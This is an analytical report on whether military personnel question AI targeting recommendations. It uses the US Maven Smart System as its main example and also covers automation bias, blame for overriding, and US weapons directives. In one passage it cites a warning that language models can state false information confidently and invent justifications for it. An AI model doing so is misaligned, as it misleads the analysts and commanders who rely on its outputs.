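# Psychological safety and the questioning of AI recommendations in armed forces

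## How AI recommendations reach military decision-makers, and what psychological safety means

Armed forces increasingly use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, identify possible targets and suggest what to do about them. When a person is left to accept, change or reject the output, the software is called an AI decision-support system. Armed forces rely on that person to catch the software's mistakes. If a program labels a water tanker as a missile launcher, somebody has to notice, tell someone with the power to act, and be listened to before the weapon is launched. Psychological safety, a concept from research on work teams, bears on whether people speak up in such cases. It means, roughly, that members of a team believe they can ask questions, object or admit a mistake without being humiliated or punished.

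Very few researchers have measured psychological safety and the military use of AI together, so any account of how the two interact has to rely on related evidence. The evidence on what happens to a recommendation before a commander sees it comes mostly from official demonstrations, company documents and journalism.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, contrasts decision-support systems, which assist people at various levels of the chain of command, with autonomous weapons, which can identify, track and attack a target without further human intervention. A decision-support system may describe a situation (where the enemy's vehicles are), predict what will happen (where the vehicles will be tomorrow) or recommend an action (which vehicles to strike, and with what).

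Discussions of weapons often focus on a person's place in the decision "loop". A person in the loop must authorise the use of force. A person on the loop supervises a system that can detect and fire by itself, and may have a few seconds to veto it. When people are off the loop, nobody is involved in the decision. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) do not count the physical control of weapons, such as the final guidance of a missile, as decision support. The term still covers very different tools, from maps of friendly and enemy forces to forecasts of who will win a battle. They want commanders to be much warier of the forecasts, because no well-understood physical law governs what an enemy will do next.

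The boundary between decision support and autonomous weapons is less clear in actual software than in written definitions. Palantir representatives told Janes, a defence-intelligence publisher, in May 2026 that parts of the company's platform can operate almost up to the point of firing. A person approves the target, and the system then connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. This still counts as decision support because a person approves the target, but that single approval is all that separates it from a weapon that selects its own targets. Much therefore depends on what that person knows and how long they have to think.

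### The Maven Smart System

The best-known system of this kind is the US military's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, when its drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. Much of what outsiders know about how the system works comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on public demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project. These sources cover the software's capabilities well but are rather poor evidence of how often it is wrong.

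Use of the Maven Smart System has grown fast. CSIS cites a figure of more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the start of the war against Iran. By Mazol's figures, around half the users in September had less than nine months' experience with the system, which is little time to learn where it fails.

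Every US combatant command was using Maven by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to make it a program of record, a formal acquisition programme with steadier funding, by the end of September (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026). On 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at all its echelons (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026). By the service's own count, about 5,500 Marines had used the system in a single month over the summer (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). The Pentagon office behind Maven changed its name in November 2026, so official documents may appear under either name.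 ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* traces the change to a presidential order that federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The office's existing programmes continue.

### One target, from sensor to commander

Defense One (2026) relays an outline of US targeting by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets, along with "no-strike" lists of places such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets with munitions, a lawyer tells the commander the consequences of various strikes, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders that send aircraft out. Maven speeds up several of these jobs without eliminating any, and it puts much of the work on one screen.

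Suppose a commander wants options against mobile missile launchers, and a drone films a long truck, actually a water tanker, beside a warehouse. The drone's video is one of many feeds. Manson counted 179 data sources behind the system at US Central Command in 2024. A computer-vision model labels the truck a launcher, and a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. No operator has judged anything yet, but the developers who chose and labelled the training images have already influenced the result. Such models tend to fail when conditions differ from those in training. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model trained to spot flooded buildings in pictures of Houston, which might not work over Germany or Russia. They add that operators cannot always see the drop in performance.

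The analyst is the first operator who can question the label. Analysts can see the image and call up radar or signals intelligence from the same map, and their job is to validate what the model has marked. The error is probably easiest to stop at this stage, because nobody else has committed to it yet, but the interface also makes it very easy to let through. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon official in charge of the system, showed in a public demonstration how a user turns something on the map into a detection and moves it into a workflow with "left click, right click, left click".

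What the analyst sees afterwards depends on permissions. *Target Workbench* (2023), a Palantir sales brochure, describes a board on which each target moves through columns from identification to strike and damage assessment. An imagery analyst would see only the columns relevant to that job, such as "In Investigation" and "Sent for Approval". The board can also require extra approvals for sensitive targets, log every change, flag ageing intelligence and show nearby entries on the no-strike list. The brochure does not name Maven, so it shows the sort of tool Palantir sells but does not establish what a given Maven user sees. If Maven's permissions work in a similar way, an analyst who has second thoughts about a target may be unable to see how colleagues at later stages have assessed it.

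The targeting officer receives a target that a colleague has already validated, along with the software's ranked list of aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The officer can question the choice of weapon, the age of the intelligence or the identification itself. But the criteria that CSIS lists from the Pentagon's demonstrations are time to strike, distance and fuel. An officer can use these to work out which aircraft would get there soonest without learning how likely the truck is to be a launcher.

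Language models have added another kind of output. A former technology chief of the programme told Manson that the models can look for patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action. An analyst can't check a paragraph about thousands of detections against a single picture, as they can with a yellow box. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also warns that language models can present false information confidently and make up justifications for it.

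The lawyer can ask whether the file supports the claim that the truck is a military object and what a strike would do to people nearby. The answers depend heavily on what others put in the file. The commander then weighs the options and decides. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* records that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, insisted in March 2026 that humans always make this final decision. That may well be true, but Bode argues that a person at the end of the process can supply the appearance of control without much effect on the outcome. The commander has a label, a validation, a ranked list of aircraft and a legal opinion, all of which rest on the same yellow box. If the analyst hesitated before clicking, the commander will know only if somebody wrote it down or said so.

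Everyone in the chain works under time pressure. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes a 2024 CSET report saying that Maven is meant to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If one commander took them all in turn, each would get 3.6 seconds. In practice a staff would share them, and the figure is a goal, not a measurement. Staffs are also shrinking. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people, where the older cell had more than 2,000. A smaller staff has fewer people to notice mistakes. CSIS holds that the system can speed up targeting with no loss of analytical rigour, but its figures cover speed and headcount, not mistakes.

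### Relying on the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is reliance on a machine beyond what its accuracy warrants, and it causes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the analyst validates the water tanker as a launcher because the box is labelled that way, though the picture shows a tanker. In an error of omission, a person misses what the machine fails to flag, as when nobody looks at a real launcher in the next street because it has no box around it. Bode notes that people tend to defer more under pressure and stress, which are common in war.

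Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Stanley reasonably defends the original Maven software by pointing out that people who stare at screens for 16 hours get tired and miss things. A night shift might send one embarrassing false alarm up the chain and ignore every yellow box from then on. This is algorithm aversion if the shift misses more launchers on its own than the software did.

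Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. An analyst with calibrated trust readily accepts the boxes over open desert, where the model has tested well, but checks each one by hand after the first snowfall. Trust can also stop matching reliability when the model is replaced, because users who know the old model's weaknesses have to learn those of the new one. Maven's language tools ran on Claude, a model made by Anthropic, until a contract dispute in 2026 led the Pentagon to require its vendors to remove it. When CSIS wrote, nobody outside could tell which model would replace it.

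Real events are harder to classify than these sketches. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, retells an episode from Manson's book. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died. The survivor, who lost an arm, said that they were farm labourers on their way home; the US military rejected his claim. The software was right that there was a vehicle, and people judged separately whether the men inside were a threat, so the facts do not show automation bias.

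### What psychological safety is

Even if the analyst notices the tanker, whether they tell anyone depends partly on what they expect to happen next. The standard definition of psychological safety comes from a 1999 paper by Amy Edmondson, a scholar of organisations. *Exploring the Utility of Psychological Safety in the Armed Forces* (Swain, Conkey and colleagues, 2024) reports it as the belief, shared by a team's members, that their team is "safe for interpersonal risk-taking". The risk is of looking ignorant, incompetent or disloyal in front of others, not of physical harm. Because the definition concerns a belief, a colonel may gladly take questions and still lead a team with low psychological safety if the staff expect sarcasm. The belief must also be shared, so one captain who is unafraid to speak up is not enough to make a team psychologically safe.

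The term "psychological safety" misleads people, as Swain and colleagues, who teach at the US Military Academy, readily admit. It does not mean comfort, since a team that has it may argue more, and a junior analyst who contradicts a major in front of the whole staff is unlikely to enjoy it. It also doesn't require consensus. In a military unit, one commander decides and carries the risk, and Swain and colleagues worry that talk of psychological safety could give people the impression that every decision is open to debate. Standards still apply to everyone. An analyst who skips a required check can expect consequences, but should not be ridiculed for reporting it.

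Of these related concepts, trust is the hardest to distinguish from psychological safety. Trust is one person's expectation about another person or a machine, while psychological safety is a group's expectation about how its members will treat someone who speaks up. A lieutenant can trust a major's judgement completely and still dread asking the major a question. Strong trust may even weaken oversight, since people who trust each other tend to monitor each other less. Swain and colleagues cite a study of self-managing teams in which this reduced monitoring hurt performance.

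### Doubting, objecting and refusing

Questioning an AI recommendation can mean doubting a system's output, objecting to a superior's decision, or refusing an unlawful order. An analyst who thinks the system's yellow box surrounds a water tanker is doubting its output. This challenges no one's authority, and the analyst may be able to settle the matter alone by checking another sensor or correcting the label. If the commander has already approved the strike and the analyst reports that the identification is weak, the analyst is objecting to a superior's decision. The commander may change course, or may hear the objection and go ahead, in which case the analyst would ordinarily carry on with the task. Refusing an unlawful order requires a judgment that the law forbids it, and doubt about a label is seldom enough by itself to support that judgment. A soldier who is ordered to commit a crime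 has to refuse whether or not the unit is psychologically safe.

When AI is part of the decision chain, doubt about a recommendation turns fairly easily into an objection to a superior. A recommendation is not an order, so an analyst who rejects the software's yellow box disobeys no one. Once a major has accepted the recommendation, however, voicing the same doubt challenges the major. The authority gradient, meaning the difference in rank or standing between two people, now matters, and speaking up is riskier even though the evidence about the truck has not changed.

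Whether an operator's doubt about a recommendation changes the decision may depend on the operator's confidence, the rank of whoever has already agreed, the time left and the commander's habits. An experiment that records only whether people spot the wrong label can test at most the first of these factors.

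## Theories of why people accept or challenge a recommendation

A challenge to a wrong recommendation succeeds only if the operator notices the error, speaks up and is heeded in time. For example, if an analyst recognises the water tanker but stays silent, the commander is no better informed than if the analyst had never looked.

Psychological safety mainly affects whether people speak up. It can't make a blurred drone image clearer, but it may indirectly help analysts interpret images, since those who aren't embarrassed to ask what a shadow means will probably get better at it. It also doesn't guarantee that commanders will act on what they hear. A colonel can thank a captain warmly for an objection and then ignore it, and a captain who has watched this happen several times may stop objecting because it seems pointless, even if they aren't afraid.

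### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Operators doubt 50 of the wrong ones and 90 of the correct ones. At first they voice 40% of their doubts. Later, under a commander who welcomes questions, they voice 80%. In both cases the commander heeds 80% of the valid challenges.

| | 40% of doubts voiced | 80% of doubts voiced |
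|---|---|---|
| Challenges to wrong recommendations | 20 | 40 |
| Challenges to correct recommendations | 36 | 72 |
| Total challenges to check | 56 | 112 |
| Errors stopped | 16 | 32 |
| Errors that pass | 84 | 68 |

If operators notice 50 of 100 errors and voice 40% of their doubts, and the commander heeds 80% of those, the team stops 16 errors (100 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 16). Speaking up twice as often would stop 32, but it would also double the checking time if every challenge takes equally long to check. Noticing all 100 errors while still voicing only 40% of doubts would also stop 32. Even a team that voiced every doubt without fear, to a commander who heeded them all, would stop only 50 unless it noticed more errors.

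The example optimistically assumes that the commander's response stays the same while the number of challenges doubles. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who respond less to an algorithm as it flags more cases, and links this to "alert fatigue", in which frequent false alarms make people less attentive. Commanders may well react similarly to human objections. If the share of valid challenges that the commander heeds fell from 80% to 40%, the 40 valid challenges would stop 16 errors, and the gain from speaking up would disappear.

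The commander may also accept mistaken challenges. If commanders in the example accepted more than about 44% of them, they would reject more correct recommendations than wrong ones. This is a real possibility, since *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) cites a finding that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. How much this matters in war depends on more than the number of mistakes, however, because striking a water tanker is a very different mistake from missing a missile launcher.

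### Why operators miss errors

The simplest explanation is that people accept a machine's output to save themselves the work of checking it. Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that a fast and confident answer encourages people to assume that the machine has already vetted it. People are more tempted to skip the check when they are tired or overloaded with information.

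Taking the shortcut need not be foolish. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) sets out a model in which a person either accepts the AI's answer or works the problem out alone. A correct decision earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs β, and working alone costs effort λ. If the person's own chance of being right is $P_H$ and the AI's is $P_{AI}$, the model's condition for accepting can be rearranged as

$$P_H - P_{AI} \le \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}$$

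Suppose that a correct decision has a value of 1, a wrong one has a value of −1 and checking subtracts 0.2. A rational operator then defers to the AI unless their own judgement is more than 10 percentage points more accurate. If a rush of targets doubles the burden of checking, the margin rises to 20 percentage points. β, the penalty for a wrong decision, reflects only what the operator feels, which may be tiny compared with the harm to the people in the truck. An operator who bears little of that harm has less reason to check, although in war checking matters most when the harm is large.

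The model assumes that people know how accurate they and the software are, which is doubtful for an analyst who has used Maven for only a few months. It does explain why time pressure and workload matter even to conscientious staff, since spending longer on one target leaves less time for the next. Supporters of these systems reply that software speeds up the tedious steps, leaving more time for judgement. Wavell Room, a British military website, disputes this, arguing that people at every stage need time to see and understand more, including those whose work comes long before the final decision to fire.

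Military personnel do not always defer to AI recommendations. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, cites experiments in which Israeli military personnel showed algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion Among United States Military Academy Cadets*, found cadets better calibrated than comparable civilians. Organisations also influence how much their people defer. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* points out that two services can use similar technology in very different ways, and that either can build automation bias into its training and procedures.

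### Why operators keep doubts to themselves

An operator who notices something odd still has to decide whether to mention it. In the worked example, only 50 of the operators' 140 doubts are justified, so an operator who speaks up will be wrong nearly two times in three, and cannot tell beforehand which doubts are justified. A major who ridicules mistaken objections will therefore deter valid ones too, even if the major sincerely wants to hear the valid ones. This is perhaps the best argument for psychological safety in a targeting cell, and that safety depends on the team tolerating honest mistakes as well as correct objections.

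Under a steep authority gradient, an analyst has more to lose by being wrong. They risk making a bad impression on the person who writes their performance report, while the benefit of a correct objection goes mostly to other people. Software can add to this imbalance. Hay describes "authority bias", a tendency to trust sources that look authoritative, and argues that precise, confident output can make a statistical prediction look like definitive guidance. An analyst who disputes the yellow box after the major has accepted it may feel that they are challenging both the major and the software. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, a research body at the US National Defense University, suggests that this could worsen over time, as people get used to a fast and consistent system and question it less, until they give its reasoning as much weight as an independent human analysis, or more.

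People of equal rank can also pressure each other to agree. In groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis popularised in the 1970s, the members of a close-knit group want to agree, which makes them less willing to examine alternatives. They may talk themselves out of a doubt that a junior facing a superior would still hold but hide. AI gives the group something to agree on very early. If three analysts each look at the yellow box and conclude that the truck is a launcher, the commander may take these as three independent opinions, though all three could rest on one computer-vision label. Discussion might expose this, but Hay cites NASA experiments in which flight crews with automated cues talked less before acting.

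Silence also becomes easier when responsibility is spread across many people and a machine. The analyst may reasonably assume that the lawyer will catch a bad target, the lawyer that the analyst has examined the picture properly, and both that the developers tested the model. The Institute for National Strategic Studies expects greater autonomy to spread authority among designers, commanders and operators and make it less clear who answers for an outcome. People may also feel less responsible for an error when they were following a machine's advice. In a preliminary study, *Following wrong suggestions* (2019), participants blamed themselves less after a computer's bad suggestion than after a person's, although the study found no significant difference in the other negative emotions it measured.

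Military ethicists disagree about the consequences. The Australian Army Research Centre describes pessimists who fear a "responsibility gap" that weakens soldiers' moral self-restraint, and optimists who expect better object detection to reduce civilian casualties. Both could be right about the same system if it made fewer errors but its operators became less inclined to question the remaining ones.

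### Blame for overriding and blame for following

An operator may consider how their decision would look in a later inquiry. If they override a correct recommendation to strike a launcher and it then fires on friendly troops, they will appear to have rejected good advice, whereas if they follow a wrong recommendation, they can say they used the approved system. Hay argues similarly that commanders might look negligent or reckless if their own judgement fails, but can plead that they used the most advanced tool available if the AI fails. Filler (2026) makes a related moral argument in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, that a commander who refuses AI that could reasonably have reduced civilian harm may also be culpable. Both offer arguments rather than data. For armed forces, it is still a hypothesis that people blame a wrong override more than wrong compliance, and the most direct tests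 of it come from medicine.

For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) surveyed about 2,000 US adults in March 2020 about a fictional doctor. An AI system advised either a standard chemotherapy dose of 900 mg or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every case. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. When the advice was standard, they rated accepting it 5.77 and rejecting it 3.87. When it was nonstandard, they rated accepting it 5.09 and rejecting it 4.55.

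Doctors who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose also gave five times that dose, so the gap between 5.77 and 3.87 reflects a departure from both the AI's advice and the usual dose. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose is more informative. The standard dose scored 5.77 when the AI recommended it and 4.55 when it did not, while the nonstandard dose scored 5.09 and 3.87. For both doses, scores were about 1.2 points higher when the AI agreed with the doctor.

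The effect seems to have shrunk since. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the study with US adults in 2023, in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. The same comparison on their figures gives about 0.4 points. They also surveyed German adults and 248 German physicians. All three groups thought accepting standard advice was more reasonable than rejecting it, but rated accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice about equally. The asymmetry therefore depends on what people regard as normal practice.

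A targeting cell has routines rather than a standard dose. If its routine is to accept the boxes that the software draws, an analyst who overrides one departs from both the software and routine, the combination that every group in the two studies rated lowest. If the cell instead holds fire until two people have independently confirmed an identification, an analyst who overrides a box may be following routine, and the penalty could disappear. A commander might therefore weaken the asymmetry by making checks routine, without changing anyone's attitude to machines.

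Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes similar evidence from a study in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. The study suggested that a radiologist who misses an abnormality that the AI flagged could be worse off legally than one who misses it without any AI. In related work described by Penn State, mock jurors were less likely to find a radiologist liable if the radiologist had agreed with the AI. Knowing the AI's error rate also reduced perceived liability. An armed force could test for the same effect at little expense by giving its investigators the error rates of its targeting software.

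The model of effort can easily include blame. Suppose an operator receives one extra unit of blame for a wrong decision they reached independently, but not for one they copied from the AI. With the earlier numbers, an operator who is right 90% of the time would then defer unless they were more than 15 points more accurate than the software, up from 10 without blame. Civilians judging invented doctors are still poor stand-ins for a military board of inquiry, so the size of the medical effect is not a reliable guide to its size in a strike cell.

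### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the person closest to it may take most of the blame, whatever they did. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the system's operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator has little control over the system but absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish develops the idea from accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Elish grants that this made the accident worse, but early news coverage put "human error" first and gave much less space to the design of the control room or to the managers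 who had let a pipe keep clogging for weeks.

Her account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard, is more relevant to human oversight. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the automation handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. At extreme angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. The pilots were formally in charge of a system that gave them misleading feedback just as they had to take over. American news coverage focused on the pilots' errors.

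*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) offers an explanation of why blame falls on the nearest operator. The operator's failure to step in is usually the easiest part of what happened for observers to see, and the operator is often the easiest person to sue. Putting a human in the loop can thus change who takes the blame without making the system safer. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends a harmful drug, after which people blame the nurse whose job was to catch the error.

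Devitt (2022), in *Bad, mad, and cooked*, applies the idea to targeting. She argues that people deserve moral blame only if they understood the situation, could intervene and were free to decide. She fears that militaries will "cook" good soldiers by placing them where these conditions are not met. An analyst who is given a label and a few seconds to assess it, and cannot see what later reviewers thought, arguably does not meet at least the first condition. Devitt still expects society to punish operators after incidents because it wants somebody to be accountable. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, is less worried about unclear responsibility, since militaries already have rules for assigning it when ships run aground or planes crash. Such rules would make it clear who answers for a strike, but that could still be the wrong person.

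The crumple zone is common enough to worry about, but it does not always occur. Elish herself gives a counterexample. The Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses, and plaintiffs and the press blamed the product. The operators had no way to see the malfunction, and months of inquiry preceded the publicity. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), participants who considered bail decisions blamed AI and human agents to a similar degree. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) reviews research with mixed results. People sometimes held even the occupants of fully automated cars responsible, but social media users blamed the driving systems as well as the drivers.

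Elish's crumple zone and the idea that AI shields people from blame can both be true, because they involve different comparisons. Elish compares the operator with the machine and its makers, while the other comparison is between an operator who followed the machine and one who overrode it. An analyst could take most of the blame whether they followed or overrode the machine, and still take more for overriding it.

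The effect of expected blame on speaking up is less clear. An analyst who expects to be made the scapegoat might object to get the doubt on record, or might accept the recommendation and hope it is right. Much probably depends on whether the organisation listens to concerns before anything goes wrong. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the software had also failed to recognise the victim. According to *What's my role?* (2024), Uber's self-driving unit had been under pressure to deliver, and its staff were discouraged from raising safety concerns.

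### Unity of command and speed

Unity of command is the principle that one commander directs everyone working on a task and is responsible for the result. Officers can reasonably worry, as Swain and colleagues do, that every decision will come to seem open to debate. They can also object that debate takes time, and that a staff fails at its job if it is still arguing when a target, such as a mobile launcher, drives away.

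The usual reply is that people can raise a challenge before a decision and still obey the decision afterwards. The analyst says that the truck looks like a tanker, the commander listens and decides, and the analyst then carries out the decision if it is lawful. This leaves the commander's authority intact and may even strengthen it, because anyone who withholds a serious doubt narrows the commander's options without the commander knowing.

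This is a good answer on authority, but it assumes everyone can tell when the decision happens. The staff may already treat a target as settled by the time a commander formally approves the strike, so an analyst who waits for "the decision" may wait too long. Facts can also change after approval. If a clearer picture shows a tanker while the aircraft is still on its way, reporting it serves the commander's intent and hardly reopens the debate. The rule needs to allow new evidence after a decision, even if it forbids further argument about the old evidence.

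The reply is weaker on speed. If each challenge in the worked example takes one person five minutes to check, the 112 challenges take more than nine hours of staff time, and the 56 take less than five. If the software produced all 1,000 recommendations in an hour, the rate that Maven's designers hope to support, more than nine people would have to check challenges full-time. That is nearly half of the 20-person targeting staff in the 18th Airborne Corps's exercises.

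Stopping each extra error would take about 17 minutes of one person's time. That is little time to spend if the target is a parked truck that could turn out to be carrying water, but it is impossible for an air-defence crew with 30 seconds before an incoming missile hits. In some tasks, human intervention also makes things worse. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whose manual tells them to stay out of the loop during a catapult launch and monitor it closely, because manual correction makes crashes more likely. So the objection is strong where time is very short or the machine is demonstrably better than the person. It doesn't justify silence in the many targeting decisions where a few minutes are available. For fast tasks, it is a reason to question the system earlier, when people set its limits and decide when to use it.

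### What evidence could confirm or refute

To test whether psychological safety acts mainly on speaking up, researchers would have to record operators' private doubts before any discussion. If it does, teams with more psychological safety should voice a larger share of the errors they notice without noticing many more. If their private detection of errors rose just as much, the effect would not be mainly on speaking up. If the authority gradient theory is right, operators should raise the same doubt less often once a superior has endorsed the recommendation, even with identical evidence on the screen.

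Time pressure and heavy workload should make people accept more wrong recommendations, and the increase should be largest where checking takes the most effort. If groupthink is the cause, teams should catch more errors when members write down their own judgement before they see the software's label or hear their colleagues. If writing it down first makes no difference, the cause is probably something else.

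The blame-asymmetry theory predicts that military investigators will judge a wrong override more harshly than equally harmful compliance with a wrong recommendation, and that operators who expect this will override less. If serving officers rated the two errors as equally blameworthy, that would be strong evidence against the theory. The crumple-zone theory predicts that investigators will blame the operator more than the designers or managers, even when the operator had little information or control.

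More challenges should also lead commanders to heed a smaller share of the valid ones, at least beyond some number. In the worked example, speaking up twice as often is still worthwhile unless that share falls by half. The objection based on unity of command would gain support if teams that questioned recommendations before a decision carried it out more slowly or less reliably than other teams. If they carried it out just as well, the only remaining drawback would be the time spent questioning before the decision.

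## What military doctrine and policy say about questioning AI and superiors

An armed force can settle some of these arguments in advance by writing down who may question a recommendation, how, and until when. Prominent published policies on military AI do this only in part. They require weapons that people can understand and switch off, and some call for measures against automation bias. They contain almost nothing on what an analyst should do once a major has accepted a recommendation that the analyst doubts. Leadership doctrine or complaint procedures may cover that case, so this gap doesn't prove that the analyst has no way to object. But it suggests that the policies treat oversight mainly as a matter between one person and a machine.

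### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 directive with the same title. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, the latter of which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. Its central provision requires these weapons to be designed to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" in using force.

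The directive doesn't make clear what counts as appropriate. Its glossary defines terms as specialised as "state transition matrix", but not this phrase. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the phrase from 2012 without resolving its ambiguities, and the Arms Control Association made a similar criticism. Leaving the phrase open has some merit, because a ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles has far less time to consider each one than a planner has to consider a warehouse. A single standard would be either impossible for the crew or far too lax for the planner. But the open wording leaves operators without a minimum to cite, so an analyst who wants five minutes to check a truck can't use the directive to show that 30 seconds is too few.

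The word "allow" also matters, because people may not exercise the judgement that a weapon allows. Other provisions partly make up for this. The services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise such judgement, and must periodically review the training so that operators and commanders understand the system's limits under realistic conditions, including enemy interference. The interface must show trained operators which actions are theirs and which are the system's. Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. These provisions should help people notice that something is wrong, although the directive does not mention automation bias.

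Operators also get some control over the weapon. If it can't complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, it must break off or get further input from the operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon must also let a person end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. An air-defence crew member who sees the system turning towards an airliner therefore has a way to stop it, at least in principle.

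The directive doesn't help the same crew member if the officer in charge wants to let the engagement continue. It provides no channel for raising doubts with a superior and no protection for anyone who does. It applies to the department's Inspector General, but assigns that office no specific duties. Its closest equivalent to a duty to speak up is a requirement that people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons do so with "appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war. A lawyer could argue that operators who hide a serious doubt are not taking appropriate care. That reading would give operators a reason to object, but it would also give an inquiry another ground for blaming those who stayed silent.

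The directive's account of what can go wrong does not fit the earlier water tanker example well. Its guidelines aim to prevent "unintended engagements", which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. If a commander approves a strike on a truck, believing it to be a launcher, the missile hits the object the commander chose. One could reply that the commander intended to hit a launcher, and the definition does include some excessive collateral damage. But its wording fits a weapon that departs from people's intentions better than it fits a wrong recommendation that changes those intentions before the strike.

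The directive's most demanding checks come long before an operator uses the weapon. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. They must verify, among other things, that the interface, training and doctrine allow appropriate human judgement. If the algorithms or intended targets later change substantially, the weapon needs a new review.

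The senior review has considerable exceptions, however. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need it, nor do some supervised systems that defend bases and ships, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military need. The directive also states that minimising failures does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. This is reasonable, since holding fire can also lead to deaths, but it means an operator who hesitates can't assume the policy will always favour caution.

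### Whether the directive covers decision support

In their memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the 2023 directive leaves out software that analyses intelligence, suggests targets or ranks courses of action. They think officials have paid such software little attention because officials presume it preserves human judgement as long as a person makes the final decision. But by then, they argue, the software has already narrowed the options. They wrote after US forces had used such systems in Iran, and they still treat the directive as the department's principal policy on lethal autonomy.

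The text supports them well. The Department of Defense expressly excludes systems "that are not weapon systems" and defines an operator as someone who operates a platform or a weapon system. An analyst who validates yellow boxes on a map is probably not an operator in this sense, so the duty to certify operators' training would not apply.

The gap may still be narrower than Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapons that use autonomy to identify potential targets, cue them to operators and prioritise the selected ones, provided that an operator keeps control over the selection. These are typical decision-support functions. Whether the directive covers decision-support software therefore depends on whether the software belongs to a weapon system, a term the directive leaves to a separate dictionary. Software in a missile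 battery that highlights approaching aircraft is presumably covered, while a map that intelligence staff use to build a target list presumably isn't. It is much less clear whether the directive covers Palantir's arrangement, in which the platform connects a sensor to a weapon after a person has approved the target.

If the directive covered the software, the service that owned it would have to test changes to it, such as replacing one language model with another, which the Pentagon has required Maven's vendors to do. The service would also have to certify training and provide an understandable interface. It would not need the three officials' approval, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. The analyst would not gain a channel for objecting, because the directive doesn't provide one for anyone.

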